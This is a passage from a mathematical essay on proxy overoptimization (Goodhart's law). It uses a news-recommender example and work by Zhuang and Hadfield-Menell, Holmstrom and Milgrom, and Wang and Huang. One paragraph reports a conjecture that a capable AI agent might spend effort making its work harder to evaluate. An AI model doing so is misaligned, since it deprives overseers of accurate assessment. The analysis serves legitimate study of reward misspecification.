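Fear of extremes is still weaker evidence of curved values than Armstrong's conclusion suggests. Readers who put a weight of 0.6 on diversity and 0.4 on clicks have linear values, yet they have good reason to fear a recommender that maximizes clicks. His conclusion assumes that the optimizer already gives every plausible reward its proper probability and scale. The robot takes both squares into account before choosing one, whereas the click-counting recommender gives diversity no weight. Armstrong stated this limit in a 2021 follow-up, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, writing that the problem "will always remain if we miss some of the key variables".

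The table compares both linear feeds with the running example, each starting from x = 20 and y = 80. It uses two measures from Neth. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest attainable true utility minus final true utility, and *actual proxy loss* is initial true utility minus final true utility. The linear columns and the last column use different units, so only their patterns are comparable.

| | 0.6x + 0.4y | 0.4x + 0.6y | √x + √y |
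|---|---|---|---|
| True utility at the start | 44 | 56 | 13.42 |
| Change from the first swap | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.05 |
| Change from the last swap | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.95 |
| Best feed (x, y) | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 50, 50 |
| True utility of the best feed | 60 | 60 | 14.14 |
| True utility at the end | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Ideal proxy loss | 0 | 20 | 4.14 |
| Actual proxy loss | −16 (a gain) | 16 | 3.42 |

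## Can true utility turn down without diminishing marginal utility?

On the linear feed's frontier, removing one diverse article makes room for one clickable article, and the value of each is fixed, so true utility keeps moving in one direction. Even with fixed values, true utility can turn down if the rate of exchange between the two attributes changes. That rate jumps when an optimizer runs out of slack, and it rises gradually when each further unit of the proxy attribute uses more of the resource than the one before.

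### Filling the empty places

Suppose a clickable article is worth 0.4 and a diverse one 0.6, and the feed starts with 10 clickable articles, 60 diverse ones and 30 empty places. The recommender fills the empty places with clickable articles and then starts replacing the diverse ones:

| Clickable (x) | Diverse (y) | Empty | True utility | Change from the next clickable article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
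| 10 | 60 | 30 | 40 | +0.4 |
| 25 | 60 | 15 | 46 | +0.4 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 52 | −0.2 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 46 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 | – |

Each filled place adds 0.4 to true utility and each swap after that subtracts 0.2, so true utility rises in a straight line to a sharp corner at x = 40 and then falls in a straight line.

In the running example, the gain from each swap shrinks from 0.054 toward zero as the feed approaches its turning point, so a designer who measured the effect on readers could see the turn coming. Here the turning point is a corner, and the designer would see no such warning. The thirtieth filled place helps readers exactly as much as the first, and the next change harms them, so the designer would learn more by counting the empty places.

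The size of the rise depends on the amount of slack. Suppose clicks have weight a and diversity has a larger weight b. Filling s empty places with clickable articles adds a × s to true utility, and then replacing all y₀ diverse articles with clickable ones subtracts (b − a) × y₀. Both amounts are 12 in the table, so true utility ends where it began. If the feed had started with 20 clickable articles and 20 empty places, true utility would have risen from 44 to 52 and then fallen to 40. If the weights were reversed, true utility in the table would never fall. It would rise from 30 to 48 as the empty places filled, and then more slowly to 60.

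The rise also depends on what the recommender does first. Filling an empty place and replacing a diverse article both add one click, so a recommender that only counts clicks has no reason to prefer the empty places. If it replaced all the diverse articles first, true utility would fall from 40 to 28 and then return to 40 as the empty places filled up. The efficiency condition of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 3 excludes this order, because an efficient robot doesn't give up diversity it could have kept.

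It is unclear how often real systems have slack. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that optimizing a proxy from a random starting point is as likely to help as to harm, but that most real systems start from a Pareto-optimal point, where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. Such a system has no slack, so if the essay is right, slack explains few of the cases in which a proxy helps at first. The claim about real systems is an expectation, not a measurement, and it seems more plausible for a mature product than for a new one. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* makes a related complaint about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, calling their result "extremely unsurprising, and perhaps misleading" because their model assumes that increasing any attribute always has a cost. But a system can have slack even under that assumption. For example, a clickable article always takes up a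 place in a feed, but in a half-empty feed it can take one that nobody was using.

With slack, the number of diverse articles readers lose for each added clickable article rises abruptly, from zero before the corner to one after it. If the boundary of the feasible region is smoothly curved, that number rises continuously. A region with many flat sides has many corners, and Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues give a geometric explanation of this sort for reinforcement learning, where expected reward is linear in how often a system visits each state.

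### When each unit costs more than the last

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four-attribute recommender has a boundary of this kind. Each unit of an attribute always adds 1 to true utility, but the sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. Raising an attribute from 2 to 3 uses 5 of that 100 (9 − 4), while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13 (49 − 36).

They say only that the feed starts with high diversity and well-being, so suppose that the two proxy attributes, revenue and engagement quality, both start at 2. If the feed is on the frontier and the two omitted attributes are equal, each of those starts at about 6.78. The recommender then raises the first pair together and lowers the second pair together:

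| Each proxy attribute | Each omitted attribute | Omitted units lost per proxy unit gained | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 0.29 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 0.47 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 0.69 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 1.60 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | no limit | 14.1 |

In the running example, each diverse article lost hurts readers more than the one before. Here every unit of diversity is worth the same to them, and the harm grows because the recommender gives up more and more diversity for each unit of revenue. In the last step of the table, the two proxy attributes together gain 0.14 and the two omitted attributes lose 2.

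True utility does rise and then fall in this example, but the fall is limited. As written, the example doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 2, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about unlimited loss, although they say it does. Their model requires that raising an attribute always uses more of the resource, but squares increase on both sides of zero, so a diversity of −3 uses as much of the limit as a diversity of 3. Pushing diversity below zero would use more of the limit, so the recommender stops at zero and true utility falls no further than 14.1. Even a robot that minimized true utility could not push it below −20.

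Their Proposition 1 gives sufficient conditions for true utility to fall without limit. Utility and cost are both additively separable, the ratio of each attribute's marginal utility to its marginal cost never increases and tends to zero as the attribute grows, and every marginal cost is always at least some fixed positive amount. A sum-of-squares cost fails the last condition because an attribute's marginal cost is zero when its amount is zero. Linear utility can satisfy all three conditions if marginal costs rise without limit.

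A rising price per click changes the result for the company that could borrow without limit. Suppose that clicks have a weight of 0.6 and cash a weight of 0.4, and that the company starts with no clicks and 100 units of cash. Suppose x clicks cost x²/100 in total, because the people who click readily are cheaper to reach than the rest. True utility then rises from 40 to 62.5 at 75 clicks, returns to 40 at 150, reaches −140 at 300, and keeps falling without limit. The proxy still rewards clicks, the attribute with the larger weight, which was enough to make it harmless when the price was constant.

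### One ratio for both kinds of curvature

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that overoptimization suggests "either decreasing marginal utility or increasing opportunity cost". Either one lowers an attribute's sensitivity, which is its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost.

Let Uₓ and Cₓ be the marginal utility and marginal cost of x, and let U_y and C_y be those of y. On the frontier, one more small unit of x uses Cₓ of the resource, and the optimizer must free that amount by giving up Cₓ/C_y units of y. True utility therefore changes at the rate

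Uₓ − U_y × Cₓ/C_y = Cₓ × (Uₓ/Cₓ − U_y/C_y)

Cₓ is positive, so true utility rises while x has the higher sensitivity and falls while y does. If the frontier is smooth, true utility turns where the two sensitivities are equal.

In the four-attribute recommender, an attribute with amount s has a marginal utility of 1 and a marginal cost of 2s, so its sensitivity is 1/(2s). Sensitivity starts at 0.25 for the proxy attributes and 0.07 for the omitted ones, and is 0.1 for all four at the turning point. When the proxy attributes reach 7, their sensitivity has fallen to 0.07 and the sensitivity of the omitted attributes has risen to 0.5. In the running example, every marginal cost is 1, so the whole change in sensitivity comes from utility. At the corner in the half-empty feed, the sensitivities are 0.4 and 0.6 and never become equal, so the rule doesn't apply there.

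If we describe the four-attribute recommender by the amount r of the limit that each attribute uses, it becomes the running example with four attributes in place of two. Since r is the square of s, the four values of r add up to at most 100, and true utility is the sum of their square roots. The feed starts with 4, 4, 46 and 46 units of the resource, reaches its highest true utility with 25 units for each attribute, and ends with 50, 50, 0 and 0.

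The conversion also works in the other direction. If the news app measured clicks and diversity by the square roots of its article counts, its utility would be linear and its frontier would be a quarter of a circle. True utility would still rise from 13.42 to 14.14 and then fall to 10. Whether the curvature is in utility or in cost depends partly on the units used to measure the attributes.

The units still matter to a designer because they determine which measurements would reveal the problem. If the designer surveyed readers on how much they valued one more unit of diversity, the answer would change in the running example but stay the same in the four-attribute recommender. In the second case, the designer might conclude that the world was linear and safe to test with a single swap. The evidence of a turning point would be in how much diversity the recommender gave up for each further unit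 of revenue.

### Workers with more than one task

The curvature can also come from a worker's costs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker who has several tasks and an employer who can measure performance on only some of them. The employer's benefit is a strictly concave function of the worker's efforts, and the worker's personal cost is strictly convex. The leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The tests cover basic skills, but the school also wants the teacher to encourage curiosity and higher-order thinking.

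If the test scores contain no noise, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking. C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of effort on higher-order thinking rises with that effort, and C₁₂ is how fast that same marginal cost rises with effort on basic skills. When scores are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the full formula also divides by a number greater than 1.

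The formula uses only the slopes of the school's benefit, so it also works when that benefit is linear. Suppose a unit of effort on either task is always worth 1, the costs are quadratic, and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂. The best bonus is then 0.5. As the school raises the bonus from zero, the combined gain to school and teacher rises until the bonus reaches 0.5, then falls, returning to its starting level at a bonus of 1 and dropping below it after that. The bonus acts as optimization pressure, and the gain turns down because of the teacher's costs. If higher-order thinking were worth 2 per unit, the best bonus would be zero, and if it were worth 3, the school would do best to penalize high test scores. These results assume, as Holmstrom and Milgrom do, that the teacher puts some effort into higher-order thinking without extra pay.

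The best bonus depends on the sign of C₁₂. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), which places this model and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's in the same family, calls tasks substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, C₁₂ would be negative and the best bonus would be larger than 1.

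In another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, true utility has no initial rise. A homeowner hires a contractor who is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between finishing on time and providing care and helpful advice. The homeowner can measure only whether the job is finished on time, but the job is worthless without care and advice. Under a fixed wage, the contractor follows the homeowner's instructions, but with any bonus for punctuality, however small, every hour spent on care costs the contractor money, so all the effort goes into finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

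Gibbons's *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001) gives a simpler model in which the true value of the work is linear. The worker takes two actions, a₁ and a₂, at a personal cost of ½a₁² + ½a₂². If the work is worth a₁ + a₂ but the employer can measure and reward only a₁, a worker offered a bonus of b per unit chooses a₁ = b and a₂ = 0. The combined gain to worker and employer is then b − ½b², which rises to 0.5 at b = 1, returns to zero at b = 2 and is −1.5 at b = 3.

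The total rises and falls in the same way here, but the fall comes from overwork, not from the incomplete measure. Beyond b = 1, the bonus pays more for a unit of effort than that unit is worth. If the employer could measure and reward both actions, the gain would be 2b − b², which also peaks at b = 1 and returns to zero at b = 2. The missing action halves the gain without moving the turning point. Gibbons points out that his cost function excludes the case in which two actions compete for the worker's attention, and that kind of competition causes the loss in the news app.

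### The same model applied to AI

In Wang and Huang's model of AI agents, the designer's objective is linear, and the curvature comes from diminishing returns to effort. They call the linear objective a simplification "for transparent proofs" and note that their results hold locally for a curved objective.

A small version of their model fits the numbers of the running example. Let an agent divide 100 units of effort between a checked and an unchecked dimension, let quality on each be the square root of the effort, and let the designer and the evaluation both use weights of 1. As before, λ measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior:

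| λ | Effort on the checked dimension | Effort on the unchecked dimension | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 36 | 14.00 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.95 |

The table contains only the downward half of the running example. At λ = 0 the agent already divides its effort optimally, so any increase in λ lowers true utility.

They also propose a distortion index, the weight that the agent gives a dimension divided by its true weight, and claim that it predicts the direction of the error. They say a checked dimension gets too little effort whenever the evaluation rewards it at less than its true weight, which puts the index below 1. The small version is a counterexample. If λ is 0.5 and the evaluation's weight on the checked dimension falls to 0.5, the index for that dimension is 0.75, yet the agent gives it 69 units of effort, when 50 would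 be best. It must get more than 50 because, by their main theorem, the unchecked dimension gets too little, and all the remaining effort goes to the checked one. The index ranks the two dimensions correctly, but the dividing line between too little and too much effort is not at 1.

Wang and Huang describe a rise and fall only in a conjecture about capability, which they represent by the size of the agent's budget. In the small version, a larger budget raises true utility if the evaluation stays fixed. At λ = 0.5 the agent always splits its effort 80 to 20, so quadrupling the budget doubles true utility, from 13.42 to 26.83. They conjecture that beyond some threshold an agent would start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that the designer could then be worse off with a more capable agent. They say the proof is incomplete. Even if the conjecture is true, true utility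 would fall because the evaluation deteriorates, not because an omitted attribute becomes scarcer.

### When returns increase

Wang and Huang assume that each further unit of effort produces less than the one before. But sometimes a further unit produces more, as when a team of reporters gets faster the longer it works on a subject. These increasing returns counteract diminishing marginal utility.

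Suppose the news app has 100 hours of work to divide between x and y, and true utility is still √x + √y. The columns on the right of the table show true utility for four different relations between hours and the amount produced:

| Hours on x | Hours on y | Amount = hours | Amount = hours^1.5 | Amount = hours² | Amount = hours³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.42 | 36.2 | 100 | 805 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 | 37.6 | 100 | 707 |
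| 80 | 20 | 13.42 | 36.2 | 100 | 805 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 31.6 | 100 | 1,000 |

Readers have the same strictly concave utility in every column, and only the production changes. When the amount is hours to the power of 1.5, returns increase too slowly to cancel the square root, so true utility still rises and then falls. When the amount is the square of the hours, the two effects cancel. The utility of each attribute then equals the hours spent on it, so moving hours from one to the other doesn't change true utility. When the amount is the cube of the hours, increasing returns outweigh the square root, and true utility falls and then rises.

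In all four columns, the sensitivities of x and y are equal at 50 hours each. That division is the best in the first two columns, no better or worse than any other in the third, and the worst in the fourth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that equal sensitivities give the highest true utility requires a convex constraint. The cubes don't meet that requirement because specializing reduces the hours needed for each further unit of an attribute.

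In the last column, an optimizer that maximizes only x ends at one of the two best possible states, even though it reduces diversity to zero. If a designer saw true utility fall from 805 to 707 and switched the optimizer off at that point, the hours would be divided in the worst possible way.

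## Exactly which kind of concavity does the argument need?

Diminishing marginal utility in each attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for true utility to rise and then fall. In the running example, √x + √y, diversity does have diminishing marginal utility, so readers miss it more as it runs out. But a feed can have this property in every attribute and still only improve as clicks replace diversity, and true utility can rise and then fall even when no attribute has diminishing marginal utility.

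Many introductory economics textbooks make a version of this mistake when they use diminishing marginal utility to derive the law of demand, which says that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Dittmer (2005) objects in *Diminishing marginal utility in economics textbooks* that advanced textbooks start from a different condition and that the two are not interchangeable. Beattie and LaFrance (2006) report in *The Law of Demand versus Diminishing Marginal Utility* that many of their students arrive convinced of the introductory derivation, and suggest that it may go back to a sentence in Milton Friedman's *Price Theory*.

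### Three conditions

Diminishing marginal utility concerns one attribute at a time, while the other stays fixed. In symbols, the second derivatives U_xx and U_yy are negative.

The other two conditions concern mixtures of states. For example, an equal mixture of a feed with 20 clickable and 80 diverse articles and a feed with 80 clickable and 20 diverse articles has 50 of each. True utility is *jointly strictly concave* if a mixture of two different states always has higher utility than the average of their utilities, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture. It is *strictly quasi-concave* if a mixture of two different states is always better than the worse of the two, so a mixture of two equally good states is better than either. The two feeds above are worth 13.42 each and their mixture is worth 14.14, as both conditions require.

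Joint strict concavity implies the other two conditions. An average is never below the lower of two numbers, so if a mixture of two states has higher utility than the average of their utilities, it also has higher utility than the worse state. When two states differ only in x, joint strict concavity reduces to diminishing marginal utility in x. There are no other implications among the three conditions.

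| Condition | What it guarantees on a straight trade between x and y |
|---|---|
| Diminishing marginal utility in each attribute | Nothing by itself |
| Strict quasi-concavity | At most one peak |
| Joint strict concavity | At most one peak, and a slope that falls all the way |

Diminishing marginal utility is not enough for the argument, because it describes the effect of changing one attribute while the others stay fixed, and a trade changes two at once.

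Strict quasi-concavity is enough for a single peak. Suppose that true utility fell and then recovered along a straight path. The bottom of the dip would lie between two better states and, because the path is straight, would be a mixture of them. Strict quasi-concavity makes a mixture better than the worse of the two, so there can be no dip. It rules out flat stretches for the same reason. Conversely, if every straight trade from every starting state has at most one peak and no flat stretch, then every mixture is better than the worse of its two states. Strict quasi-concavity is therefore also necessary if we want a single peak for all straight trades.

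*Quasiconcavity and quasiconvexity*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, illustrates how quasiconcavity differs from joint concavity with a mountain shaped like a pinched cone, which gets steeper toward the summit. A straight line from the summit to a point on the slope runs above the surface, so the surface isn't concave. But the contour lines are circles, as on a dome, and a hiker who crosses the mountain in a straight line still climbs and then descends.

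As before, none of these conditions guarantees that true utility will fall at all.

### When one attribute can stand in for another

Suppose that readers' utility is √(1.2x + y). Each attribute has diminishing marginal utility, since adding to either one alone moves the reader along a flattening curve. On the frontier, though, 1.2x + y equals 100 + 0.2x, which grows with every swap:

| Clickable (x) | Diverse (y) | Marginal utility of x | Marginal utility of y | True utility |
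|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.0588 | 0.0490 | 10.20 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0572 | 0.0477 | 10.49 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.0557 | 0.0464 | 10.77 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0548 | 0.0456 | 10.95 |

The number of diverse articles falls with each row of the table, yet the value of one more diverse article falls too. These readers value one clickable article as much as 1.2 diverse ones, so every swap leaves them better supplied overall. This lowers the value of any further article, clickable or diverse.

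The cross-derivative U_xy, the change in the marginal utility of y as x grows, measures this effect. When the recommender moves one place from y to x, the marginal utility of y changes at the rate

U_xy − U_yy

The term −U_yy is positive and represents the growing scarcity of y. In the first row of the table, −U_yy is about 0.00024, but U_xy is about −0.00028, so the marginal utility of y falls slightly.

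If utility is additively separable, U_xy is zero and only the scarcity effect remains. If the attributes are complements, so that more of one makes the other more valuable, U_xy is positive and adds to the scarcity effect. The marginal utility of x changes at the rate U_xx − U_xy, which is negative in both cases. Diminishing marginal utility is therefore enough to produce a single peak on a one-for-one trade if the attributes don't interact or are complements, but it may not be enough if they are substitutes.

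Strong enough substitutes can even turn the curve upside down. Take

U = 3x + 3y − 0.005x² − 0.005y² − 0.02xy

Within the budget, more of either attribute is always better, and both have diminishing marginal utility. But each clickable article lowers the value of the next diverse one twice as much as that of the next clickable one, as it might for readers who want a feed to do one thing well. On the frontier, U is 250 − 0.01xy. It falls from 234 at the start to 225 at 50 of each, then rises to 250 when no diverse articles are left. A designer who stopped the recommender at the first sign of harm would leave readers close to the worst feed on the frontier.

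With more than two attributes, complementarity helps the argument only when it is between an attribute that grows and one that shrinks. Between two omitted attributes that shrink together, it works against the argument. Suppose that diverse articles y and reader discussions z contribute (yz)^0.75 to true utility, so that each has diminishing marginal utility on its own. If the recommender cuts both from 40 to 20, their contribution falls by about 164. Cutting both from 20 to zero then lowers it by only about 89, because discussions are worth little when there are few articles to discuss.

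### A peak without diminishing marginal utility

Now let U = xy. The marginal utility of a diverse article is x, whatever the value of y. True utility still rises from 1,600 at the start to 2,500 at 50 articles of each kind, then falls to zero, entirely because x and y interact. As clickable articles replace diverse ones, the marginal utility of y rises from 20 to 100 because x grows, and the marginal utility of x falls from 80 to zero because y shrinks.

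Beattie and LaFrance give a more extreme example, the utility x²y², for which marginal utility increases in both attributes. In the news app, this utility rises from 2.56 million to 6.25 million, again peaking at 50 and 50, and then falls to zero.

These cases resemble the running example in the shape of their *indifference curves*, the curves that join equally good states. The slope of such a curve gives the *marginal rate of substitution*, the number of diverse articles that a reader would give up for one more clickable article. It equals Uₓ/U_y, the ratio of the two marginal utilities. On a frontier where places trade one for one, true utility rises while this rate is above 1 and falls while it is below 1. In the running example, the rate is 2 at the start, 1 at the turning point and 0.5 at x = 80. For U = xy, it starts at 4 and also reaches 1 at x = y = 50. For √(1.2x + y), it is 1.2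 everywhere, so every swap raises true utility.

McGraw Hill's *The marginal rate of substitution*, a supplement to a microeconomics textbook, derives the condition for this rate to fall as a reader moves along an indifference curve toward more x and less y:

2 × Uₓ × U_y × U_xy > (U_y)² × U_xx + (Uₓ)² × U_yy

Diminishing marginal utility makes the right-hand side negative, so the inequality is easier to satisfy, but it still fails if U_xy is negative enough. The inequality can also hold when both marginal utilities are increasing, provided U_xy is positive enough.

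At any point on the frontier where Uₓ = U_y, the inequality reduces to 2U_xy > U_xx + U_yy, which is the usual second-derivative test for whether a level point is a peak. Quasi-concavity is weaker than joint concavity because it restricts the curvature of U only in directions along which utility is momentarily level, rather than in every direction. True utility can turn along the frontier only at points where the frontier runs in such a direction.

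### Changing the scale of utility

Readers who rank feeds by xy rank them in the same order by √(xy), by the logarithm of xy, or by any other increasing transformation of it. If g is increasing, g(U) goes up whenever U goes up and down whenever U goes down, so the turning point stays where it is. Almost everything else in the table below changes:

| Utility | At x = 20 | At x = 50 | At x = 80 | At x = 100 | Swap from 80 to 81 | Swap from 99 to 100 |
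|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(xy) | 40 | 50 | 40 | 0 | −0.77 | −9.95 |
| xy | 1,600 | 2,500 | 1,600 | 0 | −61 | −99 |
| (xy)² | 2,560,000 | 6,250,000 | 2,560,000 | 0 | −191,479 | −9,801 |

Of these three, only √(xy) is jointly concave, but not strictly, because doubling both attributes doubles it. The logarithm, ln x + ln y, is strictly concave and additively separable. So readers' preferences alone don't determine whether the utility function is strictly concave or additively separable.

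Lazzati, in *Quasiconcave and Pseudoconcave Functions*, calls a property *ordinal* if every increasing transformation preserves it, and *cardinal* if it depends on the numbers a utility function assigns. Quasi-concavity and the marginal rate of substitution are ordinal, while concavity and diminishing marginal utility are cardinal.

This account began with the explanation that each unit taken from the omitted attribute does more harm than the one before. In the last two columns of the table, the final swap does more harm than the swap at x = 80 on the first two scales, but about a twentieth as much on the (xy)² scale. Jevons's pattern of mounting injury is therefore a cardinal claim, and the turning point can exist without it.

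The same distinction applies to √(1.2x + y), whose curvature comes only from the square root. Squaring it gives 1.2x + y, which is linear and ranks all feeds in the same order. These readers therefore have the linear preferences of the earlier examples, with clickable articles as the more valuable attribute.

To say how bad overoptimization is, a designer needs a scale, which the ranking of feeds doesn't provide but attitudes to risk could. Suppose that readers face an even chance of the best feed and the feed with no diversity, and that they judge gambles by average utility. Readers whose utility is xy would consider this gamble exactly as good as a guaranteed feed with about 85 clickable articles. Readers whose utility is √(xy) rank all feeds the same way, but they would consider the gamble as good as a guaranteed feed with about 93, so the two groups disagree about how bad a given amount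 of overoptimization is.

Connell and Rasmusen's *Concavifying the Quasiconcave* shows that we can nearly always find a scale on which a strictly quasi-concave utility is concave. For smooth functions on ordinary space, the extra requirements are that U has no level spots except possibly at its maximum, and that a certain measure of its curvature stays within bounds. If a utility is not quasi-concave, no increasing transformation makes it concave. For example, the quadratic utility that fell from 234 to 225 and then rose to 250 would dip in the middle on any scale. For practical purposes, then, the argument needs true utility to be strictly concave on *some* scale, which may differ from the one on which the designer first wrote it down.

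### When utility is a sum

Concavity and quasi-concavity are much closer when utility is additively separable. If U = f(x) + g(y) and both terms are strictly concave, U is jointly strictly concave and therefore strictly quasi-concave. Debreu and Koopmans proved a near-converse in 1982. *Quasiconcavity and the kernel of a separable utility* (Monteiro, 1997) states it in this form: if a sum of terms in independent variables is quasi-concave, at most one of the terms is not concave. So if U is quasi-concave and has one term for each of a hundred attributes, at least 99 of the attributes must have marginal utility that never increases.

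For smooth terms, a short calculation shows why. Choose any amounts of x and y and a trade at the reader's own marginal rate of substitution, so that utility is momentarily level. The trade adds 1/f′ of x for every 1/g′ of y it removes, and along it utility curves at the rate

f″/(f′)² + g″/(g′)²

If this sum is positive for any pair of amounts, utility dips there, which quasi-concavity forbids. So if f″ is positive anywhere, g″ must be negative everywhere, and by enough to outweigh it.

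Monteiro gives the example U = −e^(−x) + (y + 1)², in which the y term is the exception to concavity because its marginal utility, 2(y + 1), increases with y. The two fractions are −e^x, which is never above −1, and 1/(2(y + 1)²), which is never above a half, so their sum is always negative.

Suppose that x is the proxy attribute, y is the omitted attribute, one unit of y uses as much of the budget as four units of x, and the optimizer starts from x = 0 and y = 0.5. As x increases, true utility rises from 1.25 to about 1.29 at x = 0.35, then falls to 0.86 when y reaches zero. The marginal utility of y drops from 3 to 2 along the way, but overoptimization still occurs because the marginal utility of x falls faster.

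This kind of exception is impossible when there is a continuum of attributes, such as consumption at every moment of a lifetime. Monteiro proves that a quasi-concave separable utility must then be concave, since a single exceptional moment has no weight in the total.

The theorem is restrictive, and Lara (2026), in *On Debreu-Koopmans Theorem for Additively Decomposed Quasiconvex Functions with Applications*, looks for a weaker property that is always preserved when functions are added. One motive is prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which value curves one way for gains and the other for losses. If two attributes of a separable utility have such S-shaped curves, utility must fall and then rise along some straight line of trades between them.

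Lara proves that a sum of quasi-concave terms is at least *star* quasi-concave, which means that utility never rises along a straight line leading away from the best state. (The proof is about minima, so the signs are reversed here.) This doesn't help with proxies. When more of every attribute is better, the best state has all of them at their maximum, and moving away from it in a straight line only means having less. Trades along a frontier never pass through that state, so utility can have any number of peaks along the frontier and still be star quasi-concave.

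### Where Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need separability

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use additive separability only in Proposition 1, their sufficient condition for unlimited loss. Theorem 2, which the proposition supports, assumes neither separability nor concavity. It describes where true utility ends up if the omitted attributes can fall far enough, and true utility may peak any number of times on the way. Their later results, including Theorem 3, assume that U is concave and C is convex, but not that either is additively separable.

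The proof of Proposition 1 follows a straight line from any state. If no attribute shrinks along the line, cost grows until the budget runs out, because every marginal cost stays above some fixed positive amount. Otherwise some attributes shrink while others grow. The sensitivity of each growing attribute tends to zero, and the sensitivity of each shrinking one can't fall, since sensitivity never increases with the amount. Eventually every growing attribute has a lower sensitivity than every shrinking one, by at least some fixed gap. From then on, each unit of resource moved from a shrinking attribute to a growing one lowers utility by at least that gap, so utility falls without limit.

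The proof uses separability when it treats each attribute's sensitivity as depending on that attribute alone. If we measure every attribute by the resource it uses, as with the four-attribute recommender, sensitivity becomes marginal utility. Under the conditions, utility is then a sum of concave terms and the frontier is straight, as in the running example.

The argument can fail without separability, as the company that can borrow without limit shows. Let its utility be √(1.2x + y), where x is clicks and y is cash, and let each click cost one unit of cash. (The formula needs extending to states where 1.2x + y is negative, but the company never reaches them.) Each sensitivity declines toward zero as its own attribute grows, and every marginal cost is 1, so only separability is missing. The company can keep borrowing to buy clicks forever, and its true utility never stops rising.

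Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume more than they need when they prove that equal sensitivities give the highest true utility. Their proof uses the concavity of U, but quasi-concavity is enough because the location of the best state depends only on how U ranks states. Lazzati notes that a quasi-concave function whose gradient is never zero starts to rise immediately along a straight line toward any better state. Where all sensitivities are equal, utility can start to rise only in directions that use more of the resource. If the budget is fully used and the constraint is convex, every such line ends outside the budget, so no better state is feasible. The equal-sensitivity rule therefore correctly gives 50 and 50 for readers with U = xy, even though xy is not concave.

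## Where does the turning point fall, and does passing it leave us worse off than at the start?

Along a straight path, a strictly quasi-concave true utility turns at most once. To see how the turning point shifts with readers' tastes, we need a family of utilities whose curvature we can adjust. Economists often use powers:

a·x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) for the proxy attribute, and b·y^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) for the omitted one

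The weights a and b are positive, and ρ (rho) sets the curvature. The marginal utilities are a/x^ρ and b/y^ρ, so raising an attribute by 1% lowers its marginal utility by about ρ%. Utility is linear at ρ = 0, and ρ = 0.5 gives the square roots of the running example. At ρ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm replaces it, with marginal utilities a/x and b/y.

When places trade one for one, true utility turns where a/x^ρ = b/y^ρ. Rearranging gives (x/y)^ρ = a/b, and therefore

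x\*/y\* = (a/b)^(1/ρ)

where the stars mark the turning point. With equal weights the ratio is 1 for any curvature, so the turning point is at half the budget. Now suppose that clickable articles have 20% more weight, with a = 1.2 and b = 1. The feed starts as before, with 20 clickable articles and 80 diverse ones:

| ρ | x\*/y\* | Turning point (x) | True utility at the start | At the turning point | At x = 100 |
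|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 54.5 | 7.98 | 8.62 | no lower limit |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 59.0 | 28.6 | 31.2 | 24.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.19 | 86.1 | 77.1 | 85.4 | 84.1 |
| 0.05 | 38.3 | 97.5 | 89.4 | 100.5 | 100.3 |

Each row has its own scale of utility, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The turning point comes later as utility gets closer to linear. Diversity has to be scarce enough to offset the 20% difference in weight, and when marginal utility changes little with scarcity, it has to be very scarce. At ρ = 0.1, swaps start to do harm only once the feed has six clickable articles for each diverse one. By then few diverse articles are left to lose, and the fall after the turning point is small compared with the rise before it.

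The turning point comes late only because the proxy rewards the more valuable attribute. If the extra 20% goes to diverse articles instead, the turning points are at 45.5, 41.0, 13.9 and 2.5. The last two are below the starting point of x = 20, so in those cases true utility falls from the first swap. As ρ approaches zero, the curved cases approach the two linear ones, in which pushing the proxy either raises true utility throughout or lowers it throughout.

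When utility is nearly linear, a small mistake about the weights also moves the turning point a long way. If a/b were 1.08 instead of 1.2, the turning point would move from 54.5 to 51.9 at ρ = 1, but from 86.1 to 68.3 at ρ = 0.1. Even so, a designer who stopped at 68.3 when the true turning point was 86.1 would lose less than 1% of the best attainable utility.

If each unit of x uses c places and each unit of y uses one, the ratio becomes (a/(b × c))^(1/ρ). For the two-place videos considered earlier, the ratio is (1/2)² = 1/4, which gives the 17 videos and 67 articles of the best feed. The formula doesn't include the size of the budget, so for these utilities the turning point is at the same share of a large feed as of a small one.

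### Overshooting by a little

In the running example, true utility is 14.14 at the turning point and 14.07 at 60 clickable and 40 diverse articles. A recommender that stops ten articles past the turning point has lost only about a tenth of the 0.73 it gained by reaching it.

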